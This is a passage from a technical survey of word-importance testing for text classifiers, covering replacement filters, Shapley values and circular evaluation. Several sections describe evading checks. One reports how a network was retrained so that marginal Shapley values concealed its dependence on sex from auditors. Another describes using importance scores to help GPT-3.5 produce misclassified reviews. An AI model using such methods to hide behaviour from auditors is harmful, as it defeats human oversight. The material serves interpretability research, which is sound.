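Another repair gives the proposer some information about the original word. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, wanted substitutes that preserve a sentence's meaning. If they left the word fully visible, BERT gave it about 99.99% of the probability. Their solution was embedding dropout, which sets a random part of the word's numerical representation to zero so that BERT receives only a vague version of it. For "strong" in a sentence about wine "too strong to drink", the suggestions were:

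| What BERT sees | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| The mask token | hot, thick, sweet, much |
| The full word | stronger, strongly, hard, much |
| The word under dropout | tough, powerful, potent, hard |

On a standard test of lexical substitution, BERT's first suggestion matched one chosen by people 5.7% of the time when the target word was masked, 9.2% when it was left intact and 13.1% when dropout was applied to it. Even with dropout, Zhou and colleagues had to exclude the original word and rescale the remaining probabilities.

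Dropout works well for producing replacements close in meaning to the original token, but measuring importance requires some replacements that differ in meaning. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* uses dropout because masking "great" in "The movie was great" might produce "bad", which would spoil a comparison between sentences of similar meaning. But if a tester wants to know whether a classifier uses "great" and dropout supplies only "excellent" and "wonderful", the output may hardly change, and "great" will look unimportant.

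*LexSubCon* (2021) criticizes dropout for zeroing random positions of the representation. It instead mixes the word's representation with the average for its synonyms, which would push the replacements even further towards synonyms. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) joins the masked sentence to the original one, so the model has to predict a masked word but still has the original word in its input. This is a compromise between distant words and near-copies, and it may suit a tester who wants to study small changes of meaning.

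### Hiding a whole phrase

The low scores of "stepping" and "stone" arise because each word gives the other away. Hiding both removes that clue. Kim and colleagues extend their formula to two positions $i$ and $j$ by predicting one token first and the other given the first:

$$q(u, v \mid x_{-i,j}) = q(v \mid x_{-i,j})\; q(u \mid x_{-i}, v)$$

Here $v$ fills position $j$ and $u$ fills position $i$. With ten candidates for each position, the tester needs 11 runs of the proposer and 100 runs of the tested model. The ceiling becomes 1 minus the probability of the original pair, which is usually higher than the ceiling for either word alone.

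Pham and colleagues also suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for phrases than for single words. Applied to a phrase, it cannot show which word mattered, but that question may have no useful answer for a fixed expression such as "stepping stone".

### Synonyms and antonyms

Even without the original token, the score depends on what the other candidates mean. Suppose that the proposer suggests three replacements for "great" in "The film was great.", with these invented figures:

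| Replacement | Probability | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 50% | 0.02 |
| "long" | 40% | 0.30 |
| "terrible" | 10% | 0.90 |

The score is 0.22. Excluding "good" would raise it to 0.42, because a near-synonym preserves most of the information and hides the word's importance. Excluding "terrible" would lower it to 0.14, because an antonym inflates the score by adding evidence for the opposite label as well as removing "great". Excluding both would give 0.30.

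Few of BERT's predictions for a hidden word are dictionary synonyms or antonyms of it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet, a database of English words and their senses, to classify the top 30 predictions for hidden words in news articles. On average, the 30 included 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, 0.36 synonyms in some other sense, 0.06 antonyms and 0.57 other forms of the same word. The remaining 28.93 were none of these, and most of the examples in the paper have little to do with the original word.

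This is bad for adversarial attacks, which need to preserve meaning, but reassuring for importance tests that weight replacements equally. It is less reassuring for tests that weight them by probability, since one synonym at the top of the list can hold most of the probability. A word that isn't a synonym can also have the same effect on a classifier as a synonym would.

Harbecke and Alt give an example of this from the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." They drew 100 replacements for "forced" from BERT. These are some of the most frequent ones, with the classifier's resulting probability that the review is negative:

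| Replacement | Times drawn | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "familiar" | 9 | 1.00 |
| "warm" | 4 | 0.0007 |
| "cold" | 3 | 1.00 |
| "ancient" | 3 | 0.07 |
| "bold" | 2 | 0.63 |
| "wonderful" | 2 | 0.0003 |

"Warm" and "wonderful" both reverse the label, although neither is an obvious antonym of "forced", while "cold" leaves it unchanged. The average probability across the 16 replacements that BERT suggested at least twice is about 0.55, but only "bold" produced a value between 0.1 and 0.9. The score for "forced" therefore depends heavily on the mix of favourable and unfavourable adjectives suggested. With the same classifier, "forced" would get a lower score from a proposer that assigned more probability to unfavourable adjectives when the context included "condescending".

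A tester can filter the list with a dictionary. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) uses WordNet to remove synonyms, antonyms and their related forms from BERT's predictions, along with punctuation and word fragments. The researchers then removed other predictions of very similar meaning by hand, so the dictionary evidently missed some. A dictionary filter can also remove too much if it ignores word senses. In "I highly recommend it", Chiang and Lee accept "commend" as a synonym but not "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend", and such a filter would exclude both.

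Which predictions to filter out depends on what the test is meant to measure. Synonyms belong in a test of how stable the output is under ordinary changes in wording, but they make it harder to tell whether the model needs the word's meaning. It makes sense to remove antonyms when estimating the effect of losing information, though their large effects are still evidence that the model responds to the word. The safest option is to report the score with and without each group.

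### SMAB, a recent use of the filter

*SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) uses MLM replacements to score words across a whole dataset. Testing every word in every sentence would take a lot of computation, so it treats the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing those that have paid well. In SMAB, the machines are words, and a payout is a change in the classifier's label.

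Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a word, favouring those that have scored highly but still trying others.
2. Replace it in the sentences that contain it, using ten predictions per sentence from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked language model. Discard predictions that match the original word.
3. Give each sentence a local score that rises with the number of label changes. Combine the score of one random sentence, with a weight of 0.9, with the highest score of any sentence, with a weight of 0.1.
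4. Add the result to the word's running average, which is its global score.

The researchers tested the method in 200,000 rounds on about 35,000 airline tweets containing 8,498 different words, only some of which should affect a sentiment label. The place name "Newark" scored 0.04 and the first name "Jeremy" 0.09, while "exceptional" scored 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76. Most words that should not matter scored below 0.2, but a meaningless username at the end of a complaint scored 0.93. The classifier may have responded to the username, or the proposer may have filled the gap with words that carried sentiment, in which case the score reflects the replacements more than the username.

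Counting label changes makes the scores easy to understand but loses detail. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts fully, while a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't count at all. The paper also states that any combined local score above zero becomes 1. Since the highest-scoring sentence always contributes, a label change in any one sentence is enough to produce a 1. This is more likely to happen for a word that occurs in 200 sentences than for one that occurs in two, so a high global score may partly reflect how common the word is.

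Pandey and colleagues also used the scores to choose which words GPT-3.5 should change in film reviews so that it would misclassify them. The best instruction with scores succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 36% for the best instruction without them. The instructions also differed in what they allowed GPT-3.5 to change, so the scores may not account for the whole gain. Finding words that can flip a label is easier than measuring how much each word matters, and SMAB seems better suited to shortlisting words for closer testing.

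## Why the same token gets different scores under the three filters

Even with the same tested model and distance measure, the filters can give one token very different scores and can reverse the order of two tokens. The figures in the following example are invented.

### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier gives "The acting was brilliant" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and that the vocabulary holds only five other words:

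| Replacement for "brilliant" | Probability of "positive" | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| "the" | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| "of" | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| "xylem" | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Every replacement lowers the probability, so the sensitivity score is simply the average drop. The uniform filter weights the five words equally:

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.85 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.35}{5} = 0.41$$

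A frequent-token list with "the", "of" and "good" gives

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.40 + 0.05}{3} = 0.283$$

For the MLM filter, suppose that the proposer gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.5, "good" 0.4 and "bad" 0.1. The score is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.105$$

Removing the original word and rescaling the other two doubles this to 0.21.

The highest score is almost four times the lowest, and different replacement words produce them. "The" and "of" account for 94% of the frequent-token score, so it mostly measures how the classifier reacts to a broken sentence. The MLM score mostly measures the reaction to the opposite verdict, since "bad" accounts for 81% of it. If "bad" were common enough to join the frequent-token list, that one addition would raise the frequent-token score to 0.425, above the uniform score. The tiny vocabulary also makes the uniform filter look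 better than it would with a real vocabulary, where nearly every draw would be more like "xylem".

A second example is the token "up" in the review "Two thumbs up", which the classifier also rates 0.95. Suppose the same five replacements give ratings of 0.80, 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.35, an average drop of 0.50. The proposer gives "up" a probability of 0.98 and "down" the remaining 0.02, and the classifier rates "Two thumbs down" 0.05.

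| Filter | Score of "brilliant" | Score of "up" | More important token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.41 | 0.50 | "up" |
| Frequent-token | 0.283 | 0.35 | "up" |
| MLM | 0.105 | 0.018 | "brilliant" |
| MLM, original removed | 0.21 | 0.90 | "up" |

The MLM filter reverses the order of the scores, and would do so with any classifier, because a token with a proposer probability of 0.98 cannot score above 0.02. Excluding the original token from the draws reverses the order again, but the score of 0.90 then depends entirely on "down", a word to which the proposer assigned a very low probability.

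### What each score estimates

The marginal distribution of a token is how often each possible value occurs in the data, regardless of context. Draws weighted by frequency approximate it. The three-word list above is a crude version of this, since it omits rarer words and treats "good" as being as common as "the". The conditional distribution is how often each value occurs in this particular context, and draws from a masked language model approximate it. Covert and colleagues point out that a perfectly trained generative model would sample from the true conditional distribution, so the quality of the approximation depends on the model that proposes the replacements.

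Uniform draws match neither the overall frequency of tokens nor their probability in context. Covert and colleagues' objection to uniform draws would fail only for a language in which all tokens were equally common and no token helped predict the next.

After the replacement, the classifier's average output is 0.54 under the uniform filter, 0.667 under the frequent-token filter and 0.845 under the MLM filter. Only the MLM average estimates what the classifier would predict from "The acting was ___". It is high because the MLM assigns high probability to words of praise in the gap. The classifier could therefore depend heavily on "brilliant" even though the token's score under this filter is only 0.105.

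When the tester excludes the original word from the possible replacements, the average output of 0.74 no longer estimates a prediction without that word, because such a prediction cannot depend on what the word was. If the review had been "The acting was good" and the tester had excluded "good", the average would have been 0.81, although the visible words are the same. Covert and colleagues make this objection to the tabular version of LIME, a popular explanation tool, which also excludes the original value. The score of 0.21 is still valid as the average change when a different word replaces the original.

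A masked language model can propose replacements for a token even when its context occurs only once, because the model generalises from similar contexts. An alternative is to find other sentences with the same context and count which words fill the gap. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows why this fails on sparse data. If an example's values occur nowhere else, the only match is the example itself. Most long sentences occur only once in a collection, so counting would return the original word and every token would score zero.

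### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers have argued about marginal and conditional replacement mainly in connection with Shapley values, and mostly for tables of data such as loan applications. The Shapley value comes from game theory. It divides a team's earnings among its members according to what each one adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. To explain a model, researchers treat the $n$ input features as the members and the output as the earnings:

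$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. A model cannot usually run on part of an input, so the missing features need values. With $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the rest, the two options are

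$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Replacing a single token corresponds to only one term of the Shapley sum, the term in which every other feature is known. The remaining terms measure what a feature adds when other features are missing too.

SHAP, the best-known software for these calculations, defined missing features by conditional draws but used marginal ones in practice because they were easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal draws should have been the definition too. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the outside world, so to measure one input's effect, the tester should set it by hand and leave the others at their usual values, without letting them adjust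 to it.

Conditional draws can also give credit to features that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, of which it used three. The other seven still received non-zero Shapley values under conditional draws. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a model uses a forbidden feature.

The case for conditional draws starts from the fact that marginal draws can create impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of census data, where marginal draws can combine "never married" with "husband". In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues object that such combinations are out of distribution. They built an artificial dataset of 20 features in which 1% of the examples were outliers because their first five features broke the usual correlations.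 A detector found all the outliers, but marginal draws failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with the least noise and two thirds with the most, because the random splicing itself created examples that looked like outliers. Conditional draws made far fewer errors. The same problem could arise when a tester uses frequent tokens to study a model that detects ungrammatical text.

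Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither side is right in general. Marginal draws are true to the model, because they show which features it uses. Conditional draws are true to the data, because they show which features carry information about the outcome. Two experiments support this view:

- **Loans:** The researchers trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Rankings from marginal draws reduced the predicted risk much faster.
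- **Genes:** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that relied on only a few of them. Rankings from conditional draws found more of the 40.

The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it favoured marginal draws. It set one feature to its average and kept the others fixed, which is the same kind of change that marginal draws make, whereas a real applicant who pays off a debt changes several features at once. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) raises the related objection that explanations true to the model examine it outside the setting where people use it, and so reveal little about its effect on them. The distinction between being true to the model and being true to the data still holds, since learning how an algorithm works and learning what its data contain are different tasks.

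Researchers still differ on whether to use marginal or conditional draws. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool, default to marginal draws. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) also uses marginal draws, pointing out that conditional draws require estimates of complicated distributions. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses conditional draws despite this difficulty, to avoid implausible inputs. The difficulty is a weak argument against conditional draws for a single token, because a masked language model estimates the conditional distribution in one run.

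The choice may matter less to the people who receive the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations based on eight kinds of Shapley value with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Across 3,735 case reviews, no kind reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Compared with no explanation, conditional draws raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58%, while marginal draws raised them by 11%, which could be chance. The study used tables of financial and medical data, so the figures may not apply to text, but they are another reason not to treat a convincing explanation as a faithful one.

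### Two tokens that always occur together

The arguments are easier to judge with an example in which two tokens always occur together. Janzing and colleagues use two features that always agree and a model that depends on only one of them. For a version with words, suppose half of the texts in a collection are "She flew to Burkina Faso" and the other half are "She flew to Costa Rica", and a classifier has to decide whether a sentence is about Africa.

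Its output should be 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. The training data do not determine its output for "Costa Faso" or "Burkina Rica", which never occur. Four different rules therefore give perfect results on the real sentences. For "She flew to Burkina Faso", replacing one token at a time with marginal draws gives these scores:

| What the classifier requires | Output for "Costa Faso" | Output for "Burkina Rica" | Score of "Burkina" | Score of "Faso" |
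|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Burkina" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Faso" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both words | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Marginal draws distinguish the four rules, which supports Janzing and colleagues. These draws correctly give "Faso" a score of zero when the classifier requires only "Burkina". They are less informative when either word is enough, because both words then score zero.

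Conditional draws give zero to both words under all four rules. When "Faso" is visible, the hidden word can only be "Burkina", so the replacement is always the original. Conditional Shapley values are also the same under all four rules, but they are 0.25 for each word. With neither word known, the expected output is 0.5. Whichever word is revealed first raises it to 1 and the other adds nothing, so they share the credit equally. Janzing and colleagues object to this result because "Faso" gets half the credit even when the classifier ignores it.

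That objection does not apply to replacing one token at a time. If the output does not depend on a token, every replacement produces a distance of zero, so the token's score is zero under any filter. The MLM filter has the opposite problem, because it gives "Burkina" a score of zero even when the classifier depends only on that token.

As with "stepping", a score of zero can correctly indicate that a token is redundant. *MinShap* (2026) criticises ordinary Shapley values because they can be positive for a feature that adds nothing once the others are known, which is unhelpful when choosing a small set of features. By that standard, "Burkina" and "Faso" should both score zero, but this doesn't mean that both words can be dropped.

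In this example, the four classifiers behave identically on every real sentence, and marginal draws distinguish them only by their outputs for the impossible inputs "Costa Faso" and "Burkina Rica". Whether those outputs matter depends on the purpose of the test, as it does for other out-of-distribution inputs.

More practically, Frye and colleagues worry that a developer could exploit these inputs to hide a bias. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new model made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. Conditional Shapley values were similar for both models. In the word example, a classifier that requires "Faso" treats the real sentences exactly as the first classifier does, but an auditor who tests only "Burkina" with marginal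 draws will find nothing.

The MLM filter would not help this auditor, because it also gives "Burkina" a score of zero. Conditional Shapley values reflect the dependence only through the terms in which both words are missing. A simpler remedy, as with "stepping stone", is to replace the pair as a unit, since drawing the two words separately would bring back the impossible combinations. If the draws return "Burkina Faso" half the time and "Costa Rica" the other half, the pair scores 0.5 under all four rules.

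Covert and colleagues found signs of the same problem in images of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels help to predict one another. They ranked the pixels by importance in several ways, then removed them in order. The conditional rankings came from a second model trained to imitate the classifier when pixels are missing, and they used the same model to carry out the removals. When they removed the most important pixels first, a better ranking produced a larger loss. Rankings made by testing one pixel at a time gave an average loss of 0.43 with conditional draws and 0.88 with marginal ones. Conditional Shapley values, which also test pixels while others are missing, reached 3.15. When they removed the least important pixels first, testing one pixel at a time worked slightly better with conditional draws than with marginal ones.

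## When one model both supplies the replacements and judges the result

The test on handwritten digits may have favoured the conditional rankings, because the model behind them also carried out the removals. Replacement tests on text can have the same weakness. They involve a proposer, a tested model and often a grader, which either checks the quality of the importance scores or rates how far the tested model's answers changed. These roles can overlap in three ways:

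| What overlaps | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer and the tested model | BERT suggests replacements for a classifier built on BERT | The test omits words that both models handle badly |
| The rule for scoring and the rule for grading | BERT's replacements produce the scores and also check them | A method gets credit for agreeing with itself |
| The writer of the variants and the judge of the answers | One chatbot rewords the prompt and rates the replies | The judge misses differences that the writer also ignored |

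### A proposer related to the tested model

A BERT classifier is a copy of BERT trained further on labelled text. If BERT also proposes the replacements, they will mostly be words that the classifier's pretraining made familiar in that context. For example, if the pretraining text predates the recent slang "mid", meaning "mediocre", BERT would rarely suggest it as a replacement for "great" in "The film was great." If the classifier wrongly treats "mid" as praise, the test will not reveal the error, though it might with a proposer trained on newer text.

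There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Hase and colleagues used BERT to propose replacements for BERT classifiers and RoBERTa for RoBERTa classifiers, so their results cannot separate the effect of the proposer from the effect of matching it to the classifier. Averaging over the proposer's predictions often disturbed the classifiers more than the mask token did, so matching did not guarantee favorable results. Kim and colleagues used BERT to propose replacements for an LSTM, a convolutional network and a BERT classifier, but they scored each importance method with one overall average instead of comparing related and unrelated pairs of proposer and classifier.

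The overlap is complete in perturbed masking, a technique for studying BERT through its own predictions. To measure how much "great" affects the prediction of "fun" in "The film was great fun.", the tester hides "fun" with the mask token and records BERT's internal representation at that position. The tester then hides "great" as well and records the representation again. The impact of word $j$ on word $i$ is the distance between the two:

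$$I_{ij} = d\big(H(x_{-i})_i,\; H(x_{-i,j})_i\big)$$

Here $H(\cdot)_i$ is the representation at position $i$, and $x_{-i,j}$ is the text with both words hidden. The method uses only the mask token, so it samples no replacement words.

In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) calculated this impact for every pair of words in a sentence and used the results to work out its grammatical structure. They then compared the structures with linguists' annotations. On 1,000 sentences, the method linked 41.7% of words to the right grammatical head, compared with 10.2% for a BERT with random weights and 35.0% for a rule that links every word to the next one. Without the annotations and that rule, the method would have looked much more successful than it was.

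The outside standard was not perfect either. In "It closed on Sunday", the method treated "on" as the head of "on Sunday", while the annotators chose "Sunday". Wu and colleagues point out that another established annotation scheme also makes "on" the head.

### The same rule for scoring and grading

A common way to check importance scores is to alter a text's highest-scoring tokens one after another and plot the probability of the original prediction. If the scores are good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. This check requires a rule for altering tokens, such as deleting them or replacing them with BERT's predictions, and it is partly circular if the same rule produced the scores.

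The circularity is easiest to see when the grader alters only one token. Let $D_i(R)$ be the fall in probability when rule $R$ alters token $i$. The method that picks the token with the largest $D_i(R)$ gets the best grade. A method that uses $D_i(R)$ as its importance score always picks that token, so no other method can beat it, whatever the classifier relies on. With several tokens this is no longer guaranteed, because the effects of altering tokens together differ from those of altering each one alone, but the method probably keeps an advantage.

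For example, suppose that two words in a film review have these effects, with invented figures:

| Word | Fall after deletion | Fall after BERT's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "stepping" | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "good" | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Leave-one-out ranks "stepping" first, and input marginalization ranks "good" first. If the grader deletes each method's top word, leave-one-out scores higher, 0.30 to 0.20. If the grader uses BERT's replacements instead, input marginalization scores higher, 0.25 to 0.01.

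When Kim and colleagues introduced input marginalization, they used BERT's predictions both to supply the replacements and to judge the result, because deleting or blanking words during grading would bring back the strange inputs they were trying to avoid. They stopped after replacing 20% of the tokens, because BERT's predictions may get worse when too much of a sentence is missing. On 700 sentences from film reviews, the average area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for replacement with an unknown-word token and 0.528 for replacement with a padding token. They did not test deletion in this comparison.

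Pham and colleagues added deletion both as a way to score words and as a way to grade the scores. For grading by replacement, they inserted the proposer's most probable word, whereas Kim and colleagues had drawn words at random from its predictions. These are the areas under the curve, where lower is better:

| Data and proposer | Grading rule | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
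|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | Replacement | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews, BERT | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Replacement | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | Replacement | 0.480 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | Deletion | 0.498 | 0.452 | 0.460 | 0.442 |

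Input marginalization was the best method whenever the grader replaced words and the worst whenever it deleted them. On film reviews with BERT, it led by 0.005 under replacement but trailed the best method by 0.049 under deletion. Even the small lead depended on a minor setting, since using every candidate with a probability of at least 0.00001 instead of the top ten changed the method's area from 0.492 to 0.482, a difference twice as large as the lead.

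The reversal probably occurs because BERT often restores the original word. When the grader hides "stepping" and BERT puts it back, the output does not change, so the grader does not penalise a method for giving "stepping" a low score. A grader that deletes the word does penalise the low score if the classifier depends on that word.

Changing the proposer from BERT to RoBERTa did not remove the reversal, because RoBERTa then supplied the replacements for both scoring and grading. The experiment did not test BERT replacements for scoring with RoBERTa replacements for grading. The classifier probably changed too, because the areas for deletion and the padding token also changed under deletion grading, and neither method uses a proposer.

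In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) independently found the same reversal in a BERT classifier of film reviews. They compared the methods by area, where smaller is better. Input marginalization scored 0.617 and leave-one-out 0.666 when the grader replaced words, but 0.588 and 0.526 when it deleted them. Measuring the average fall in probability instead of the area did not change which method did better under each rule.

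They also tested HEDGE, which scores a stretch of text after replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. It came last in all four of these comparisons, but first when they graded by padding the words each method rated unimportant. They could make any of the three methods come first by changing the grading rule.

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods, because nobody can establish which way of altering the text is faithful. This seems slightly too strong, since a method that scores best under several kinds of alteration it does not use has better support than one that scores best only under its own. But a single area under the curve is weak evidence unless the researcher also reports how the test altered the text.

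### One model that writes the variants and rates the answers

Chatbot testers sometimes use large models to reword a prompt and then rate how much the answer changed. Using the same model for both jobs could make a word look less important than it is. If the model suggests "pause" to replace "breath" because it treats the two words as nearly equivalent, it may also overlook the difference between the answers they produce.

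*Preference Leakage* (2025) defines a similar problem in model evaluation, which it calls *preference leakage*. One model generates training data, a second model learns from that data, and a judge rates the second model's answers. If the judge is related to the model that generated the data, it gives inflated ratings compared with an unrelated judge of similar ability.

In an importance test, the model writes altered prompts instead of training data. The test also compares two answers, so some of the judge's bias can cancel out. Suppose an unbiased judge would give the original answer 6 out of 10 and the answer to the altered prompt 4. If a biased judge adds one point to both, the difference is still 2, but if it adds a point only to the answer to the prompt it wrote, the difference falls to 1.

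Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, used a design with only part of this overlap. They measured which words matter in instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step." For each word, GPT-4 wrote synonyms and related words, and the researchers also tried removing the word. A separate model discarded variants that were too different from the original, then GPT-4 checked the rest for grammar and sense. This left about nine variants per word.

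The tested models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, a Llama 2 model and a Mixtral model. A fixed rule measured each variant's effect. For classification, it recorded whether the answer changed, and for translation, the change in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. GPT-4 therefore could not bias these measurements, but it could still affect the scores through the variants it wrote and accepted.

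This could affect one of the paper's findings, that word importance in the proprietary models was closer to human judgements than in the open ones. OpenAI made GPT-4 and both proprietary models, which might explain part of the difference. Repeating the test with variants from another company's model would help settle this.

### Changing the proposer

The simplest remedy for a related proposer is to use one from another model family. The drawbacks are mostly practical, since the tester has to convert words between different vocabularies and check that the new proposer predicts well on this kind of text. However, models with different names are not necessarily independent. RoBERTa's training text includes the Wikipedia articles and books that BERT learned from, so the two may share many gaps. Changing the proposer also does not fix a shared grading rule, as the RoBERTa experiment showed.

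Testing several proposers with several tested models gives more information. With two of each, the tester can compare related pairs with unrelated ones. Suppose that the same word receives these scores, with invented figures:

| Proposer | Score in a BERT classifier | Score in a RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The related pairs average 0.12 and the unrelated pairs average 0.20. Each proposer and each classifier appears once in each average, so a proposer that always suggests more disruptive words, or a classifier that always reacts more strongly, would raise both averages equally. The gap of 0.08 therefore suggests that the relationship between the models lowers the score. A single word could show such a gap by chance, so the tester should average the gap over many words and texts.

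For a sentence of 20 tokens with ten candidates per token, using three proposers and three tested models instead of one of each raises the total from 221 model runs to 1,863. Adding three graders gives 27 combinations of proposer, tested model and grader. Running every combination on only a small random sample of texts, and using one unrelated pair for the rest, reduces the number of runs.

### Grading with another rule or another model

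A fair comparison of two importance methods should alter the text in a way that neither method uses. Deletion is not a neutral test of input marginalization against leave-one-out, because leave-one-out itself deletes tokens. The padding test by Ju and colleagues is closer to neutral for this pair, and leave-one-out did slightly better on it, with an average fall of 0.935 compared with 0.928. But a text full of padding is very unlike an ordinary review. Testing with several ways of altering the text takes more runs and may not produce a single winner, in which case the tester should report the disagreement.

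Another model can also judge the result. In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) trained one model to judge whether a sentence follows from another and a second to recognise paraphrases. They scored words by finding how many they could mask without changing a model's prediction. They then removed the words that mattered least to the first model and measured the second model's accuracy.

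Removing 30% of the words from both sentences lowered the paraphrase model's accuracy from 85.1% to 82.6%, while removing the same number of random words lowered it to 70.0%. The scores evidently identified words that mattered for both tasks.

This is good evidence if the aim is to find words that matter to a sentence's meaning, as it was for Javorský and colleagues, but weaker evidence that the scores are faithful to one model. Their paraphrase model gave punctuation unexpectedly high scores, probably because some of its training examples contained two sentences and were paraphrases only of other two-sentence examples. If the model did use punctuation this way, the high scores were faithful, but a grader trained on another task could mark them as mistakes.

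Human annotations have the same drawback. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time. People would presumably mark words in the question as important, but many of the model's answers hardly depended on them.

Prompts whose decisive word is known in advance provide a safer test. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 20 such prompts, including "Say the word green", where changing "green" should change the answer. Their method gave the decisive word the highest score in 90% of the prompts, compared with 60% for LIME, which removed words at random. This check requires little computation and does not need a model as judge. However, such prompts are much simpler than most real ones, so success on them is only a minimum requirement.

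### Retraining the classifier

A researcher can also train a new classifier on altered text so that deletions and blanks are no longer unusual inputs for it. In the remove-and-retrain test, the researcher removes the highest-scoring words from every training example, trains a new classifier and measures its accuracy on test examples altered in the same way. The more the accuracy falls, the better the importance scores are supposed to be.

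This test takes a lot of computation. Pham and colleagues trained 90 classifiers to compare two importance methods and a random control at three removal rates, with two ways of removing words and five training runs for each combination. As Hase and colleagues point out, the test also evaluates large sets of scores together, so it cannot show whether the scores for one text are right.

A more basic problem is that the new classifier is not the model being tested. If the original classifier relies only on "great" in reviews that also contain "superb", a new one can learn to use "superb" after the researcher removes "great". Its accuracy may hardly fall, even though the original classifier used "great". The test is therefore better at showing which words carry information about the label than which words a particular model depends on.

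Hase and colleagues propose training the tested model itself on altered text. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by a modest average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. But the tester must control the training, so an auditor of a finished commercial model cannot use this method. Hase and colleagues also thought that making the altered copies with a masked language model's predictions would take too much computation, so they did not try this remedy with the MLM filter.

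### Counterfactual generators as graders

A counterfactual generator rewrites part of a text to change a model's prediction while keeping the text fluent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used such generators to grade importance scores for next-token models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a separate language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label.
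2. Hide the 10% of tokens that an importance method ranks highest in a new text.
3. Give the editor the gapped text and the label that the tested model ranked second, then run the tested model on the edited text.
4. If the prediction has not changed, hide another 10% and try again, up to a limit of 50%.

An importance method gets a better grade if the editor needs to change fewer tokens. On film reviews with a specially trained Gemma model, editors had to change 33% to 37% of the tokens on average, depending on the editor, when using scores from erasing one token at a time. They had to change 44% to 46% when using random rankings.

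The edited texts were also much less often out of distribution for a general-purpose version of Gemma. The researchers counted a text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. Across three importance methods, 1% to 11% of the edited texts met this criterion, compared with 20% to 81% when the researchers deleted the tokens and at least 93% when they used a mask token or an unknown-word token. For the specially trained Gemma, the share was below 3% with every way of altering the text, so the extra work of training an editor has less obvious benefits for that model.

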